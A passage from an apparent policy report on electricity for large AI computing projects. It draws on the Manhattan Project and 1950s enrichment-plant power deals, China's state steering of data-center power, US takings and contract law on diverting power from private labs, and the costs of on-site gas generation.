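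Reed calculates that the 200 million kilowatt-hours Oak Ridge used in August 1945 were 0.9% of average monthly national generation, which was about 22.7 billion. Nichols's figure of one-seventh would have meant an average demand of about 4.4 GW, far more than TVA's entire capacity. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of TVA alone, since Oak Ridge's 310 MW was about an eighth of TVA's capacity.

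Even 0.9% was a lot for one site. A 2.7 GW AI campus running at full power all year would use about 24 TWh, a little over 0.5% of current US generation.

### The AAA rating and what others gave up

The Army had more trouble getting equipment and materials than getting electricity. The War Production Board ranked orders from AA-1 downward, with AAA above AA-1 for emergencies. Military supply officials at first offered the bomb project only AA-3, which put it behind many other war programs.

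In September 1942 General Leslie Groves, who had just taken over the project, asked the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, for authority to issue AAA ratings whenever he needed them. Nelson agreed after Groves threatened to go to President Roosevelt. Berg and Ho mention the AAA rating as a precedent for using the Defense Production Act to put an AI project's orders first.

AAA was the country's highest priority rating, but Groves promised to use it sparingly because an AAA order could take a pump or motor from a warship or a plant making aviation fuel. AA-3 was too weak for everyday purchases, and the project didn't get AA-1 for them until July 1944, after much of the construction was over. AAA therefore helped the project get around particular shortages, but most of its orders still had to compete with the rest of the war effort.

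Other users gave up factory time and materials for the project. TVA moved workers and equipment from its other jobs, and the Army took nearly 60,000 acres around Oak Ridge, forcing out about 3,000 people. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to use instead in the wiring of Y-12's magnets. TVA's other customers don't appear to have lost much electricity to Oak Ridge, because TVA added capacity faster than the plants' demand grew.

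### The expansion of the 1950s

Most of Y-12's calutrons shut down soon after the war, but K-25's method was cheaper and stayed in use. When the Korean War began in 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons plants, decided to expand Oak Ridge and build similar plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio. Paducah and Portsmouth are among the sites now on offer for AI campuses.

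| Enrichment site | Supplier | Power plants | Capacity for the AEC | First to last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | TVA | Kingston | 1,600 MW | 1954–1955 |
| Paducah | TVA | Shawnee | About 1,000 MW | 1953–1956 |
| Paducah | Electric Energy Inc. | Joppa | About 1,000 MW, including some for its owners | 1953–1955 |
| Portsmouth | Ohio Valley Electric Corporation | Kyger Creek and Clifty Creek | About 2,365 MW | 1955–1956 |

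These plants had a combined capacity of about 6 GW. At full power all year, they would have generated about 52 TWh, or almost 9% of the roughly 600 TWh that US utilities produced in 1956. That share is close to ten times Oak Ridge's in 1945. Actual use would have been somewhat lower if the plants often ran below full power.

Congress funded the first four units of the Kingston steam plant on 6 January 1951. The Tennessee Valley Authority's *The Kingston Steam Plant* (1965) records that construction began that April, and that the first unit started in February 1954 and the ninth in December 1955. The plant cost $198 million, or $124 per kilowatt, and was the largest known steam plant in the world until 1963. All of its net output went to Oak Ridge.

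TVA also supplied about 1,000 MW to Paducah from its Shawnee plant. Private utilities supplied the rest of Paducah's power and all of Portsmouth's. Five of them formed Electric Energy Inc. to build the Joppa plant in Illinois, across the Ohio River from Paducah. A larger group formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) on 1 October 1952, which signed a 25-year contract with the AEC two weeks later. According to the contract, the Portsmouth plant needed power "in a large amount which is not now available". OVEC's two coal plants, the largest that private industry had built until then, started operating in 1955.

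The AEC had the right to essentially all of OVEC's capacity, according to a regulatory filing by Kentucky Utilities (2011), one of OVEC's owners. In return, OVEC got a customer for 25 years. OVEC's owners agreed in 1953 to buy any electricity that the AEC didn't use. The government later extended its contract to 2005, but it gave notice in September 2000, and the contract ended in April 2003.

Both plants still run. The Ohio Valley Electric Corporation's *Annual Report* (2025) gives output of 11.2 million megawatt-hours for 2025, the highest since 2019, and attributes this partly to growing demand from data centers. The government gave up its claim on more than 2 GW near Portsmouth about two decades before AI developers started looking for power there.

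### The Dixon-Yates dispute

The government could also lose time arguing about who should supply its power. In the early 1950s TVA wanted to build a 450 MW plant at Fulton, Tennessee, to serve the growing Memphis area. President Eisenhower's administration preferred private power companies and refused to fund it. TVA's chairman, Gordon Clapp, replied that TVA would then have to cut its deliveries to the AEC.

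In December 1953 the budget director, Joseph Dodge, proposed that the AEC buy 450 MW from a private plant and leave TVA's power for TVA's other customers. Judge Madden writes in *Mississippi Valley Generating Co. v. United States* that two utility executives then warned that a plant near Paducah would have no other buyer if the AEC later needed less electricity. The shortage was around Memphis, some 200 miles away.

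Edgar Dixon and Eugene Yates, who headed two southern utility groups, offered to build a power plant at West Memphis, Arkansas. It would deliver 600 MW to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) at the middle of the Mississippi River. TVA's customers would use this power, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) would pay for it, and TVA would keep supplying the AEC at Paducah. Government analysts found the first offer too expensive, and the AEC did not sign a contract until November 1954.

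Supporters of TVA saw the deal as a way to weaken public power. They gained a better argument when Senate investigators learned that Adolphe Wenzell, a vice president of the investment bank First Boston, had advised the budget office on the project while his bank stood to earn fees from financing it. Memphis then decided to build its own power plant, which removed the need for the deal, and the government cancelled the contract in July 1955.

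The companies sued for their costs. Madden's court ruled for them in 1959, partly because government officials had known about Wenzell's position when they hired him. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co* (1961) because of the conflict of interest. The companies lost an award of $1.87 million, according to Time. From 1965, TVA leased the plant that Memphis had built and ran it for the city.

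After more than a year and a half of negotiation and politics, the AEC had gained no new electricity. It could tolerate this because TVA kept supplying Paducah. A public AI project without an existing supply would have lost that time. It could easily face a similar dispute if the government had to choose between TVA and a private utility, or between a utility and a frontier lab that offered to share its power.

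### What carries over to AI

This history offers little precedent for using electricity to hold back private labs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved the large-scale production of bomb material for the government, so the AEC had no American competitor. During the war, the aluminum industry came closest to being a rival for TVA's electricity, but the government wanted its aluminum for aircraft. In both periods the government mainly added generating capacity. A frontier AI lab differs from these customers because the government could deny it power in order to slow it down.

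The comparison better supports the claim that a government could speed up a public project. The US once devoted almost 9% of its electricity to enrichment, so it could probably support even the 18.5 GW needed in the corrected version of Berg and Ho's national project. Running at full power all year, that project would use about 162 TWh, or less than 4% of current US generation. The government could also use the AEC's method again, by signing a 25-year contract for the whole output of new plants, having private utilities finance and build them, and letting those utilities sell whatever the project didn't use.

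The AEC's suppliers could order equipment from American factories without waiting behind several years of data center orders, and they built coal plants before modern environmental law. Even with these advantages, they needed about three years to produce the first power and up to five to finish. If Congress funded a plant in January 2027 and the builders kept to Kingston's schedule, the first 150 MW would arrive in February 2030 and the full 1.6 GW in December 2031. Microsoft expects to have 2.7 GW at Fairwater in 2028.

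Oak Ridge was faster in 1943 because the Army built its plants where TVA already had power and could add more. A public AI project in a hurry would have to look for similar sites, and the frontier labs are now looking for them too.

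## How China directs power to computing

The US government had to make deals with private utilities to power its uranium enrichment plants in the 1950s. China's government owns most of the country's electricity industry and can stop a large data center before construction. If control over power can put a public AI project ahead of private labs anywhere, it should do so in China. But the government has mostly used this control to steer private companies toward certain regions and chips, and there is no sign that it has held those companies back to help a public rival.

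### Ownership, approvals and prices

Two central state companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run nearly all of China's power grid, and state companies own most of the large power plants. The grid companies have also started to influence when data centers use electricity. Li (2026) reported in *Shanghai’s computing-grid coordination marks a national first* that State Grid's Shanghai subsidiary had led what an official newspaper called the largest adjustment of computing load in a single city.

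The energy review is the strongest tool for stopping a private project. Under national rules that took effect in September 2025, a developer may not start building until the project passes it, according to Lexis China's *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). Inner Mongolia's version of these rules also bars a finished project from operating if it skipped or failed the review.

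The size of a project determines who reviews it. Under draft rules in Zhejiang province, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, would review projects in "key sectors" that use at least 500,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year. At about 0.3 kg of coal per kilowatt-hour, a data center with a steady load of 190 MW would reach that threshold. If Beijing counts AI as a key sector, the NDRC could block any data center campus large enough for frontier AI. No US federal agency has a comparable veto over a private data center on private land.

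Planners also set efficiency and location rules. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the 2022 limits on power usage effectiveness (PUE) as 1.25 for eastern data centers and 1.2 for western ones. The average for very large facilities was still 1.34 at the end of 2025 (CCPIT, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026). Under a national action plan for data centers (2024), new large data centers should go first to designated clusters. A city that fills less than half of its existing racks (the cabinets that hold servers) should generally not plan more large centers.

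The NDRC sets the fees for using the grid, while large customers can negotiate the price of the electricity itself within limits. Local governments compete by offering their own incentives. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million yuan (about $7 million) in computing vouchers, as Lian (2026) reported in a Chinese statistics newspaper. In the same newspaper, Zhang and Xu (2026) described electricity rebates in the city of Jiujiang, which is also seeking lower tariffs.

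In 2026 the central government began to plan computing and electricity together. The annual government work report for the first time called for their coordinated development, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026) noted that the energy plan for 2026–30 was also the first to include AI's power demand. Provinces and large cities turn this guidance into projects. Chongqing's government (2026), for example, supports a computing base in Xinjiang, over 2,000 km away, that companies would build on market terms.

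### East Data, West Computing

The NDRC launched its main siting program, East Data, West Computing, in February 2022, when eastern regions were short of land and energy for data centers. Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) describes eight computing hubs and ten data center clusters. The four hubs in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia were to take work that doesn't need an immediate response, such as background processing, offline analysis, storage and backup. The other four, in more developed regions, would keep services such as telemedicine that need fast connections.

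The western hubs are well suited to training AI models because the chips exchange most of their data within the campus. Sending 60 terabytes of text, enough to train a large language model, would take less than six days over a 1-gigabit-per-second line. A hub in Gansu is less suited to answering users' questions because each reply has to travel across the country.

By June 2024 the hubs had attracted 43.5 billion yuan (about $6.1 billion) of direct investment, much less than the $100 billion that developers plan to spend at Paducah alone. TechRadar's *China is spending billions on eight national datacenter hubs* put the hubs' capacity at 1.95 million racks and their utilization at 63%.

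Growth has been faster since then. Guizhou's computing capacity nearly tripled in 2025, to more than 150,000 petaFLOPS, and the province aimed for 190,000 in 2026, according to China Daily (2026). One petaFLOPS is a million billion operations per second. Electricity use at the eight hubs rose by an average of 39.5% a year over three years, and by 66.5% at the Inner Mongolia hub, according to National Energy Administration figures reported by the Hong Kong newspaper am730 (2026).

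China had 13.73 million racks and 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI computing at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT. If the PFLOPS figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese figures for AI computing usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated the world total at 15 million. Global Times reports that 42 Chinese clusters have at least 10,000 AI chips each. A cluster of 10,000 chips is small for a frontier lab, which could need over 700,000 H100s for a single 100-day training run.

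### Idle racks and slow connections

Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that only 34–41% of racks in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters were in use. Many western centers stored data instead of computing, and analysts began to call the program "Eastern Data, Western Storage". Even the official 63% may overstate how much the hubs are used, because rack utilization usually measures whether a rack holds equipment and gives little indication of how heavily its chips are used.

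National electricity figures also suggest idle capacity, but less clearly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024), a state research institute, counted 8.1 million racks using 150 TWh in 2023. By 2025 the number of racks had grown by 70%, but the NEA put computing's electricity use at 170 TWh, only 13% higher. The two bodies may not have counted the same facilities.

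Distance is part of the problem. Data from Qingyang travel west to Lanzhou and then southeast to Xi'an before reaching the east coast. A private 1-gigabit line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be 75% of a job's total cost. Cheap western electricity can't make up for that on a small job with a lot of data, but it could on a training run that uses thousands of chips for months.

Mismatched hardware is a more serious problem for AI. Some customers sent jobs designed for graphics processors to centers that had only ordinary processors, and others found the software incompatible. In an April 2026 report on AI computing services, the same academy still described mixed hardware, network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply with demand as growing constraints on the industry.

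Local officials caused much of the overbuilding. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences blamed some local governments for rushing to build without a clear plan for using the centers. Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed the equipment. This should reduce the number of empty buildings, but it also ties new capacity more to commercial demand than to a national AI strategy.

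### Cheaper power for domestic chips

Electricity discounts are the clearest case of local governments using power prices to influence AI companies. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting large data centers' electricity bills by up to 50%. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* lists ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the recipients. To qualify, a center must run on Chinese processors and AI chips, according to TechRadar's *China offers Alibaba and other domestic giants half-price data center energy*.

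The discount compensates companies for using less efficient hardware. Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity* quotes an estimate that Chinese chips are 30% to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules. For the same work, a company's bill relative to one for H20s would be:

relative bill = (1 − discount) ÷ (1 − efficiency loss)

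With the full 50% discount, a company whose chips are 30% less energy-efficient than H20s pays 71% of what it would pay for electricity with H20s at full price. If its chips are 50% less efficient, it pays the same amount. The discount can therefore offset the extra electricity cost of less efficient chips, but it doesn't make chips faster or easier to get.

The saving on electricity is also small compared with the cost of the chips. At an illustrative price of half a yuan per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW center running all year would save about 219 million yuan, or $31 million, while its chips would probably cost billions of dollars.

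Nobody appears to have published evidence that the discounts changed which chips companies bought. US restrictions on Nvidia had already pushed companies toward domestic chips, which raised their power bills, so the provinces may have paid for a switch that was happening anyway. All these accounts rely on one newspaper report based on unnamed sources, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* notes.

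### Whom the state supplies

The discounts depend on the hardware a company uses, not on who owns the company, so a private lab can get one by buying chips that qualify.

The siting program has also been open to private companies. Hanso's list of investors includes Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei, the three state telecom companies and, in Ningxia, Amazon Web Services. The AI lab DeepSeek has deployed models at the Wuhu cluster. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, suggests that China's large technology companies rely on state-backed data centers as much as on their own, and that this may be why they spend so little on AI infrastructure. The largest US companies outspend them by about eight to one.

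Large companies seem to gain the most from the program. Dong, Dong and Ma (2026) compared listed Chinese companies between 2014 and 2023 and found that the program increased their use of data, especially at large companies. However, they measured data use from the text of annual reports, which may partly reflect what managers wanted to say about data. Their figures also end less than two years after the program's launch.

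China's public AI research includes the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and a large scientific computing cluster that opened in Zhengzhou in April 2026, but the government doesn't appear to have denied a private lab electricity to help either one. The government can directly assign only a limited amount of computing, which CCPIT puts at 110,000 PFLOPS, for industry, scientific research and government services. This computing is probably spread over many sites. If all of it were suitable for AI, it would equal about 110,000 H100s, or 15% of what a 100-day run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need.

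### Whether power or chips hold Chinese labs back

China is adding generating capacity about ten times as fast as the United States, according to figures from the NEA and the US Energy Information Administration. The table combines these figures with Smith and colleagues' estimates for US data centers and Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity added in 2024 | About 430 GW | About 49 GW |
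| Generating capacity added in 2025 | About 540 GW | About 53 GW |
| Electricity used by data centers | 170 TWh in 2025 | 192 TWh in 2024 |
| Forecast for 2030 | 800 TWh | 649 TWh |
| Share of AI supercomputer performance in 2025 | About 15% | About 75% |

The gap in usable electricity is smaller than the gap in capacity. Most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, and its solar panels produce on average about an eighth of their rated output. The US capacity figures also include batteries.

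Growth in consumption better indicates how much power data centers could use. The NEA expects national demand to rise by about 600 TWh a year until 2030, according to The Standard's *A 5-second AI Video consumes 10 phone charges*. That adds an average load of 68 GW each year, enough for 25 campuses the size of Microsoft's Fairwater. Computing would account for about a fifth of the increase if the forecast for 2030 is right.

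China's chips need far less than that. If all of China's AI computing ran on H100s, it would draw about 3 GW, including cooling. Even if Chinese hardware needed twice as much, one year's growth in the power supply could power it about 11 times over. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. For now, chips limit Chinese labs much more than power does.

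Some parts of the grid are nevertheless under strain. In November 2026, Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* reported that computing was putting growing pressure on the grid and described pilots that move less urgent work to hours when renewable power is plentiful. The government plans to spend more than 5 trillion yuan ($740 billion) on the grid between 2026 and 2030, partly to deal with regional imbalances.

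### Central control as an advantage and as a source of waste

China builds a lot of power supply before customers arrive, which supporters of central control can cite as an advantage. *Moving bits instead of watts*, an October 2026 paper, models companies moving data centers away from places short of energy. In this scenario, about 90% of the relocated capacity in China could use ordinary grid supply, because the country has recently built so many power lines and plants. American developers with the same plans would have to wait in the interconnection queue. Surplus power also lets Chinese labs use less efficient chips than would be practical where electricity is scarce.

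Critics would reply that the same system produced the half-empty clusters. Local officials had reasons to build data centers whether or not anyone needed them, and chips that might have served one large training run ended up in many smaller sites. Energy planners also have aims besides AI. Ma argues that Beijing wants data centers in the west partly to absorb surplus solar and wind power, as other countries become less willing to import Chinese solar and wind equipment. A lab may not want to train its next model at a site in Qinghai chosen to use up solar power.

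The evidence fits both views, because China is good at building power plants but bad at matching computing to customers. The advantage would matter more if Chinese factories could supply enough good chips. Power might then become the constraint, and the NDRC could approve a public campus while leaving Alibaba's application in the energy review. But Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are among the main customers for domestic chips and western data centers, so holding them back would hurt two industries Beijing is trying to build up.

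## Legal limits on taking power from private data centers

In the United States, a private lab that lost its electricity to a public AI project could sue. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and the same rule binds states and cities. But labs buy most of their electricity under contract, and a Supreme Court decision from 1923 suggests that the government can requisition contracted power without paying the buyer.

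A lab's chance of compensation depends on what the government does:

| Government action | Would the lab get compensation? | Likely measure |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a new connection | Very unlikely | Lost value of the land, if it has no other use |
| Delays a connection | Unlikely | Lost use of the land during the delay |
| Curtails an existing customer | Unlikely in a general shortage, possible if the cut serves the public project | Lost use of the campus |
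| Requisitions power that the lab has contracted to buy | Probably not, though the power plant's owner would | Market value of the electricity |
| Requisitions power from a plant that the lab owns | Yes | Market value of the electricity |
| Breaks its own contract with the lab | Often, depending on the contract and the reason | Contract damages |

### Refused and delayed connections

A lab waiting for a power connection owns its site but has no right to the power yet. An application alone is not normally property, so if the lab were refused a connection, it would have to argue that the refusal had taken the value of its land.

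Courts judge most claims that a regulation has taken property by three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much the owner lost, how much the regulation interfered with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the nature of the government's action. New York had refused to allow an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. The owner lost millions of dollars a year in expected rent, but the Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the terminal could still earn a reasonable return. A data center developer denied a grid connection would probably lose for the same reason, since the land could still be used for a warehouse or for a data center with its own power plant.

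Delays are even harder to challenge. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), planners had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The Court held that the pause was not automatically a taking, although it suggested that judges should be skeptical of moratoria longer than a year. Computing capacity at the largest AI site has been doubling every seven months, and at that rate it would grow 24-fold in 32 months. A lab could therefore fall far behind during a delay without being entitled to compensation.

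The lab would do better to ask a court to overturn the refusal, for example under the federal ban on undue preference. It could also rely on *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). An Illinois village had refused to connect a homeowner to the water supply unless she gave up a wider strip of land than her neighbors had. The Supreme Court let her sue on the claim that the village had no rational reason to single her out. But governments can usually meet this standard easily, and a court might accept national defense as a rational reason.

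### Cutting off a working data center

The owner of a running campus has a stronger claim, because it has spent tens of billions of dollars in reliance on its connection. But supply terms usually allow cuts during shortages, so the owner can't claim it expected uninterrupted power.

The closest wartime precedent is also discouraging for labs. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, so that miners and equipment could move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The order lasted until mid-1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners nothing, because it had not occupied or used the mines. A wartime order cutting power to all large data centers to keep factories running would closely resemble this one.

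The government would find it harder to defend switching off one lab to power its own AI campus. In *Penn Central*, the Court observed that judges have often found a taking when the government acquires resources for its own public functions. Switching off the lab would be close to taking its power for government use, as the government did with a paper mill's power at Niagara Falls in the First World War.

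### The paper mill and the steel buyer

The Niagara Falls Power Company owned a canal that could divert 10,000 cubic feet of water per second. International Paper had the right to draw 730 cubic feet per second of that for its mill, and New York law treated the right as real estate. In December 1917 the Secretary of War requisitioned all the electricity the canal could produce. His representative wrote to the power company that the order was meant to cut off the mill's water and so increase the company's output. The mill went without the water from 7 February to 30 November 1918. A lower court found that this had cost International Paper $304,685.36 in overhead, but dismissed its claim.

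In *International Paper Company v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed that decision. The government had argued that it took only electricity, and that it never took delivery because it let the power company sell to a list of private war suppliers. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected both arguments. The mill had owned the use of the water, and the government had used all of that water for another purpose. A public AI project therefore could not avoid paying by sending requisitioned power to a private partner.

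Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy steel plate from Allegheny Steel at well below the market price. In October 1917 the government requisitioned Allegheny's entire output for 1918 and told the company not to fill Omnia's order. Omnia claimed $990,000. In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court agreed that a contract is property but held that the government had not taken this one.

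The Court reasoned that a contract consists of the parties' obligations to each other, and the government had not acquired those but had only made them impossible to perform. If Allegheny had refused to deliver, the government would have enforced the requisition law, not Omnia's contract. Allegheny, if the government had refused to pay, could have claimed just compensation rather than the low price in Omnia's contract. The Court also worried that under the opposite rule, the government would have owed money to all the disappointed customers of the railroads, shipyards and factories it had taken over during the war.

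Omnia's lawyers said that its founders had effectively paid in advance by selling Allegheny the equipment and property for a steel mill, worth $3.7 million, for only $500,000 in cash plus the right to cheap steel. Omnia's $990,000 claim was its share of that discount. A lab that prepays for electricity could lose its money in the same way.

The distinction between the two decisions is narrow, and three justices dissented in *International Paper*. Both companies lost a supply they had expected to use, but the mill owned part of the water, while Omnia had only Allegheny's promise to sell it steel.

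### A 20-year power contract

Suppose a lab has a 20-year contract to buy 1 GW from a nuclear plant at $80 per megawatt-hour, and the market price has risen to $100. The government then requisitions the plant's output. Under *Omnia*, it would owe the plant's owner the market value, about $876 million a year, which is more than the owner earned under the contract. It would owe the lab nothing for the loss of a discount worth $175 million a year.

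How much this hurts the lab depends on how the power reaches it. Under many power contracts, the plant sells into the grid, the campus draws from the grid, and the contract mainly fixes the price. A lab with this kind of contract would keep its grid connection and could buy other power, as long as the region had enough. A lab whose campus takes its electricity straight from the plant could be left without power.

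The lab would have more protection if it owned the plant, or a share of the plant that state law treated as real estate, because it would then be in the mill's position. A cheaper precaution is a contract clause that requires the plant's owner to give the lab part of any government compensation.

### Why the lab probably can't sue its supplier

Section 707 of the DPA prevents customers from suing a supplier for failing to deliver if the supplier was obeying an order under the act. As Haynes Boone explains, it covers failures that result "directly or indirectly" from compliance. The protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid.

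Courts have read the shield broadly. In the 1960s McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because it put military work for the Vietnam War first. Eastern won about $24.5 million at trial. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court overturned the award and held that the shield could cover delays caused by informal government requests as well as formal orders.

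Together, the steel decision and the liability shield can leave a lab with nobody to sue. If the government puts a priority rating on its own turbine order, the manufacturer can deliver the lab's turbine a year late without paying damages. The government hasn't taken any property, because the lab didn't yet own the turbine. If the lab already owned it, requisitioning it would be an ordinary taking, and the government would owe the turbine's market value.

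The same could happen with electricity if the government tried to use a rated order to divert it. A power company that obeyed the order would probably be safe from the lab's claim, even if a court later ruled the order unlawful.

Suppliers also have to respond quickly. In December 2026 the Interior Department adopted its own procedures for rated energy orders, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). A supplier generally has 15 working days to accept or reject an ordinary rated order and 10 for one with the higher DX rating, so a lab could lose its place in line within three weeks.

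### When the government breaks its own contract

Some labs may depend on contracts with the government, such as a lease on DOE land or a supply agreement with the Tennessee Valley Authority. If the government breaks one, the lab can sue for breach and may recover any lost profits it can prove.

The government's main defense is the sovereign acts doctrine. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the government sold silk to a dealer, but its Railroad Administration then stopped rail shipments of silk, so the dealer lost the chance to resell at a profit. The Supreme Court held that the government was not liable as a seller for the effects of its "public and general acts" as a sovereign.

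The sovereign acts defense is much weaker when the government targets its own contracts. During the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, and several banks became insolvent on paper. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable. Under the main opinion, the government can't use the defense for a law substantially aimed at freeing it from its own promises.

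An emergency order that cut every large customer in Kentucky would therefore resemble the silk embargo. A law that cancelled one lab's lease at Paducah to make room for a public project would resemble the banking case, and the government would have to return at least what the lab had paid. In *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000), the government had to repay two oil companies $156 million after a new law blocked them from using their offshore leases on the agreed terms.

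The contract can remove much of this protection. By law, the Army's leases must include a clause letting it revoke them at any time, unless it decides that omitting the clause would serve national defense or the public interest. Lenders would probably insist on omitting it before they financed a gigawatt campus, but a lab renting space at Fort Bliss should check whether the Army's lease there includes it.

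### A bill for 1 GW

If the government idled a 1 GW campus for a year, the bill could be anything from nothing to about $13 billion, depending on what a court decided it had taken. The estimates below assume that:

- the campus would have used 8.76 million megawatt-hours, worth $100 each on the market, for which the lab pays $80
- its chips and servers cost $30 billion and last five years, while its buildings and electrical equipment cost $15 billion and last 15
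- it would rent for $13.3 billion a year, including electricity, the rate implied by OpenAI's reported contract with Oracle ($300 billion over about five years for 4.5 GW)

| What the court says the government took | Compensation for one year |
|---|---|
| Power that the lab had only contracted to buy | Nothing to the lab, $0.88 billion to the plant's owner |
| Power from a plant that the lab owns | $0.88 billion |
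| Use of the campus, measured by depreciation | $7 billion |
| Use of the campus, measured by rent less the electricity saved | $12.6 billion |

The two lower figures are more likely. Courts usually award compensation for the property taken, not for damage to the owner's business. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government took a family's farmland for a weapons testing ground, and the Supreme Court refused to compensate them for the loss of their corn-canning business. The lab could claim the rent if the government took over the campus, because rent is the usual measure for a temporary taking. It could also try to persuade a court that cutting its power amounted to taking the campus.

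In *United States v. Twin City Power Co.* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court held that compensation under the Fifth Amendment is based on the owner's loss, not the taker's gain. If the government took a lab's power for the public project, it would therefore owe only what the lab had lost, even if an extra gigawatt gave the project a decisive lead.

Even $12.6 billion is about 5% of the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho assumed for a national project. It is more than twice what federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission, but it might not come out of the project's budget, since a permanent federal fund pays most court judgments against the United States. But if the government expected to pay that much, it would do better to rent a campus, because it would get the chips as well as the electricity.

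### Foreign owners

Investment treaties give some foreign owners another way to bring a claim. They typically require a government to treat investors fairly and to pay fair market value for an investment it expropriates. Many let the investor take its case to international arbitration. Arbitrators usually award money, so a treaty claim wouldn't get the power back in time. Some treaties have broad exceptions for national security.

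The foreign companies most involved in DOE's sites can't bring arbitration claims against the United States under a trade or investment treaty. The United States has no treaty with Japan that would allow SoftBank to bring one. Brookfield is based in Canada, and the trade agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 ended new claims of this kind between Canada and the United States. South Korean investors can still use arbitration under their country's trade agreement with the United States. American labs have similar rights in Poland and Romania, but not in France or Germany.

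### Whether a court would stop the diversion

A court is most likely to stop the government if no law authorizes its action. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Fifty-five days later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power.

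A president who seized a lab's power plant today would have a similar problem. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress has kept a power like the one used at Niagara for when the country is at war or war is imminent. Otherwise, a lab could probably get a court order blocking an outright seizure within weeks or months.

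If a statute does authorize the taking, the lab usually has to let it happen and sue for money afterwards. The Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that courts can't block an authorized taking for public use when the owner can claim compensation later. The paper mill lost its water in February 1918 and won its case in January 1931. A lab that won $12.6 billion after a similar 13-year wait would be paid for its lost year, with interest, but the public project would have kept its lead.

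A government that chose its methods carefully could therefore divert a good deal of power from private data centers. It could use priority ratings for equipment, delay new connections under general rules and, if Congress authorized it, requisition only contracted power. It would risk an early defeat in court if it seized a lab's property without statutory authority or singled out one company without a good reason. Even an unlawful order might stay in effect long enough to matter, as DOE's orders for the Campbell coal plant did. Congress could remove most of the remaining obstacles by authorizing requisitions for a national AI project with full compensation. Labs' challenges would then mostly concern the amount of compensation.

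## Private data centers that make their own power

A frontier lab that can't get grid power, or fears losing it, can generate its own electricity. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has installed more than a gigawatt of gas turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, without air permits. A plant with no grid connection avoids the grid operator's queue and curtailment rules, but it still needs fuel, equipment and a site.

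### Three arrangements

An off-grid campus runs entirely on its own power plant. Other campuses have both their own plant and a grid connection, and can use either as their main supply. Under co-location, a campus sits beside a grid-connected power plant and takes some of that plant's output directly.

| Arrangement | Speed | Cost per megawatt-hour (MWh) | Reliability | Permissions still needed |
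|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-grid | Months with mobile turbines, years with a large gas plant | About $80 to $120 in the example below | Depends on spare units and the gas supply | Air permit, gas connection, water, zoning |
| On-site plant with grid backup | First power in months, full grid supply later | Similar for the on-site share, plus grid charges | Usually the best, because each source can cover for the other | The same, plus a grid study and a utility contract |
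| Co-location | Fairly quick if the plant exists and the lines need little work | A negotiated price, plus grid charges | Good while the plant runs, then depends on the grid service | A revised grid agreement, state rules on retail supply, zoning |

For a rough cost estimate, suppose a lab buys small gas turbines at $2,000 per kilowatt, installs 20% more than it needs, and wants a 10% annual return. The turbines are 40% efficient, gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, and maintenance costs $12 per MWh. The electricity costs about $82 per MWh if the turbines run for 15 years, and about $118 if the lab scraps them after five because its grid connection has arrived. American industrial customers paid an average of roughly $85 per MWh in 2025.

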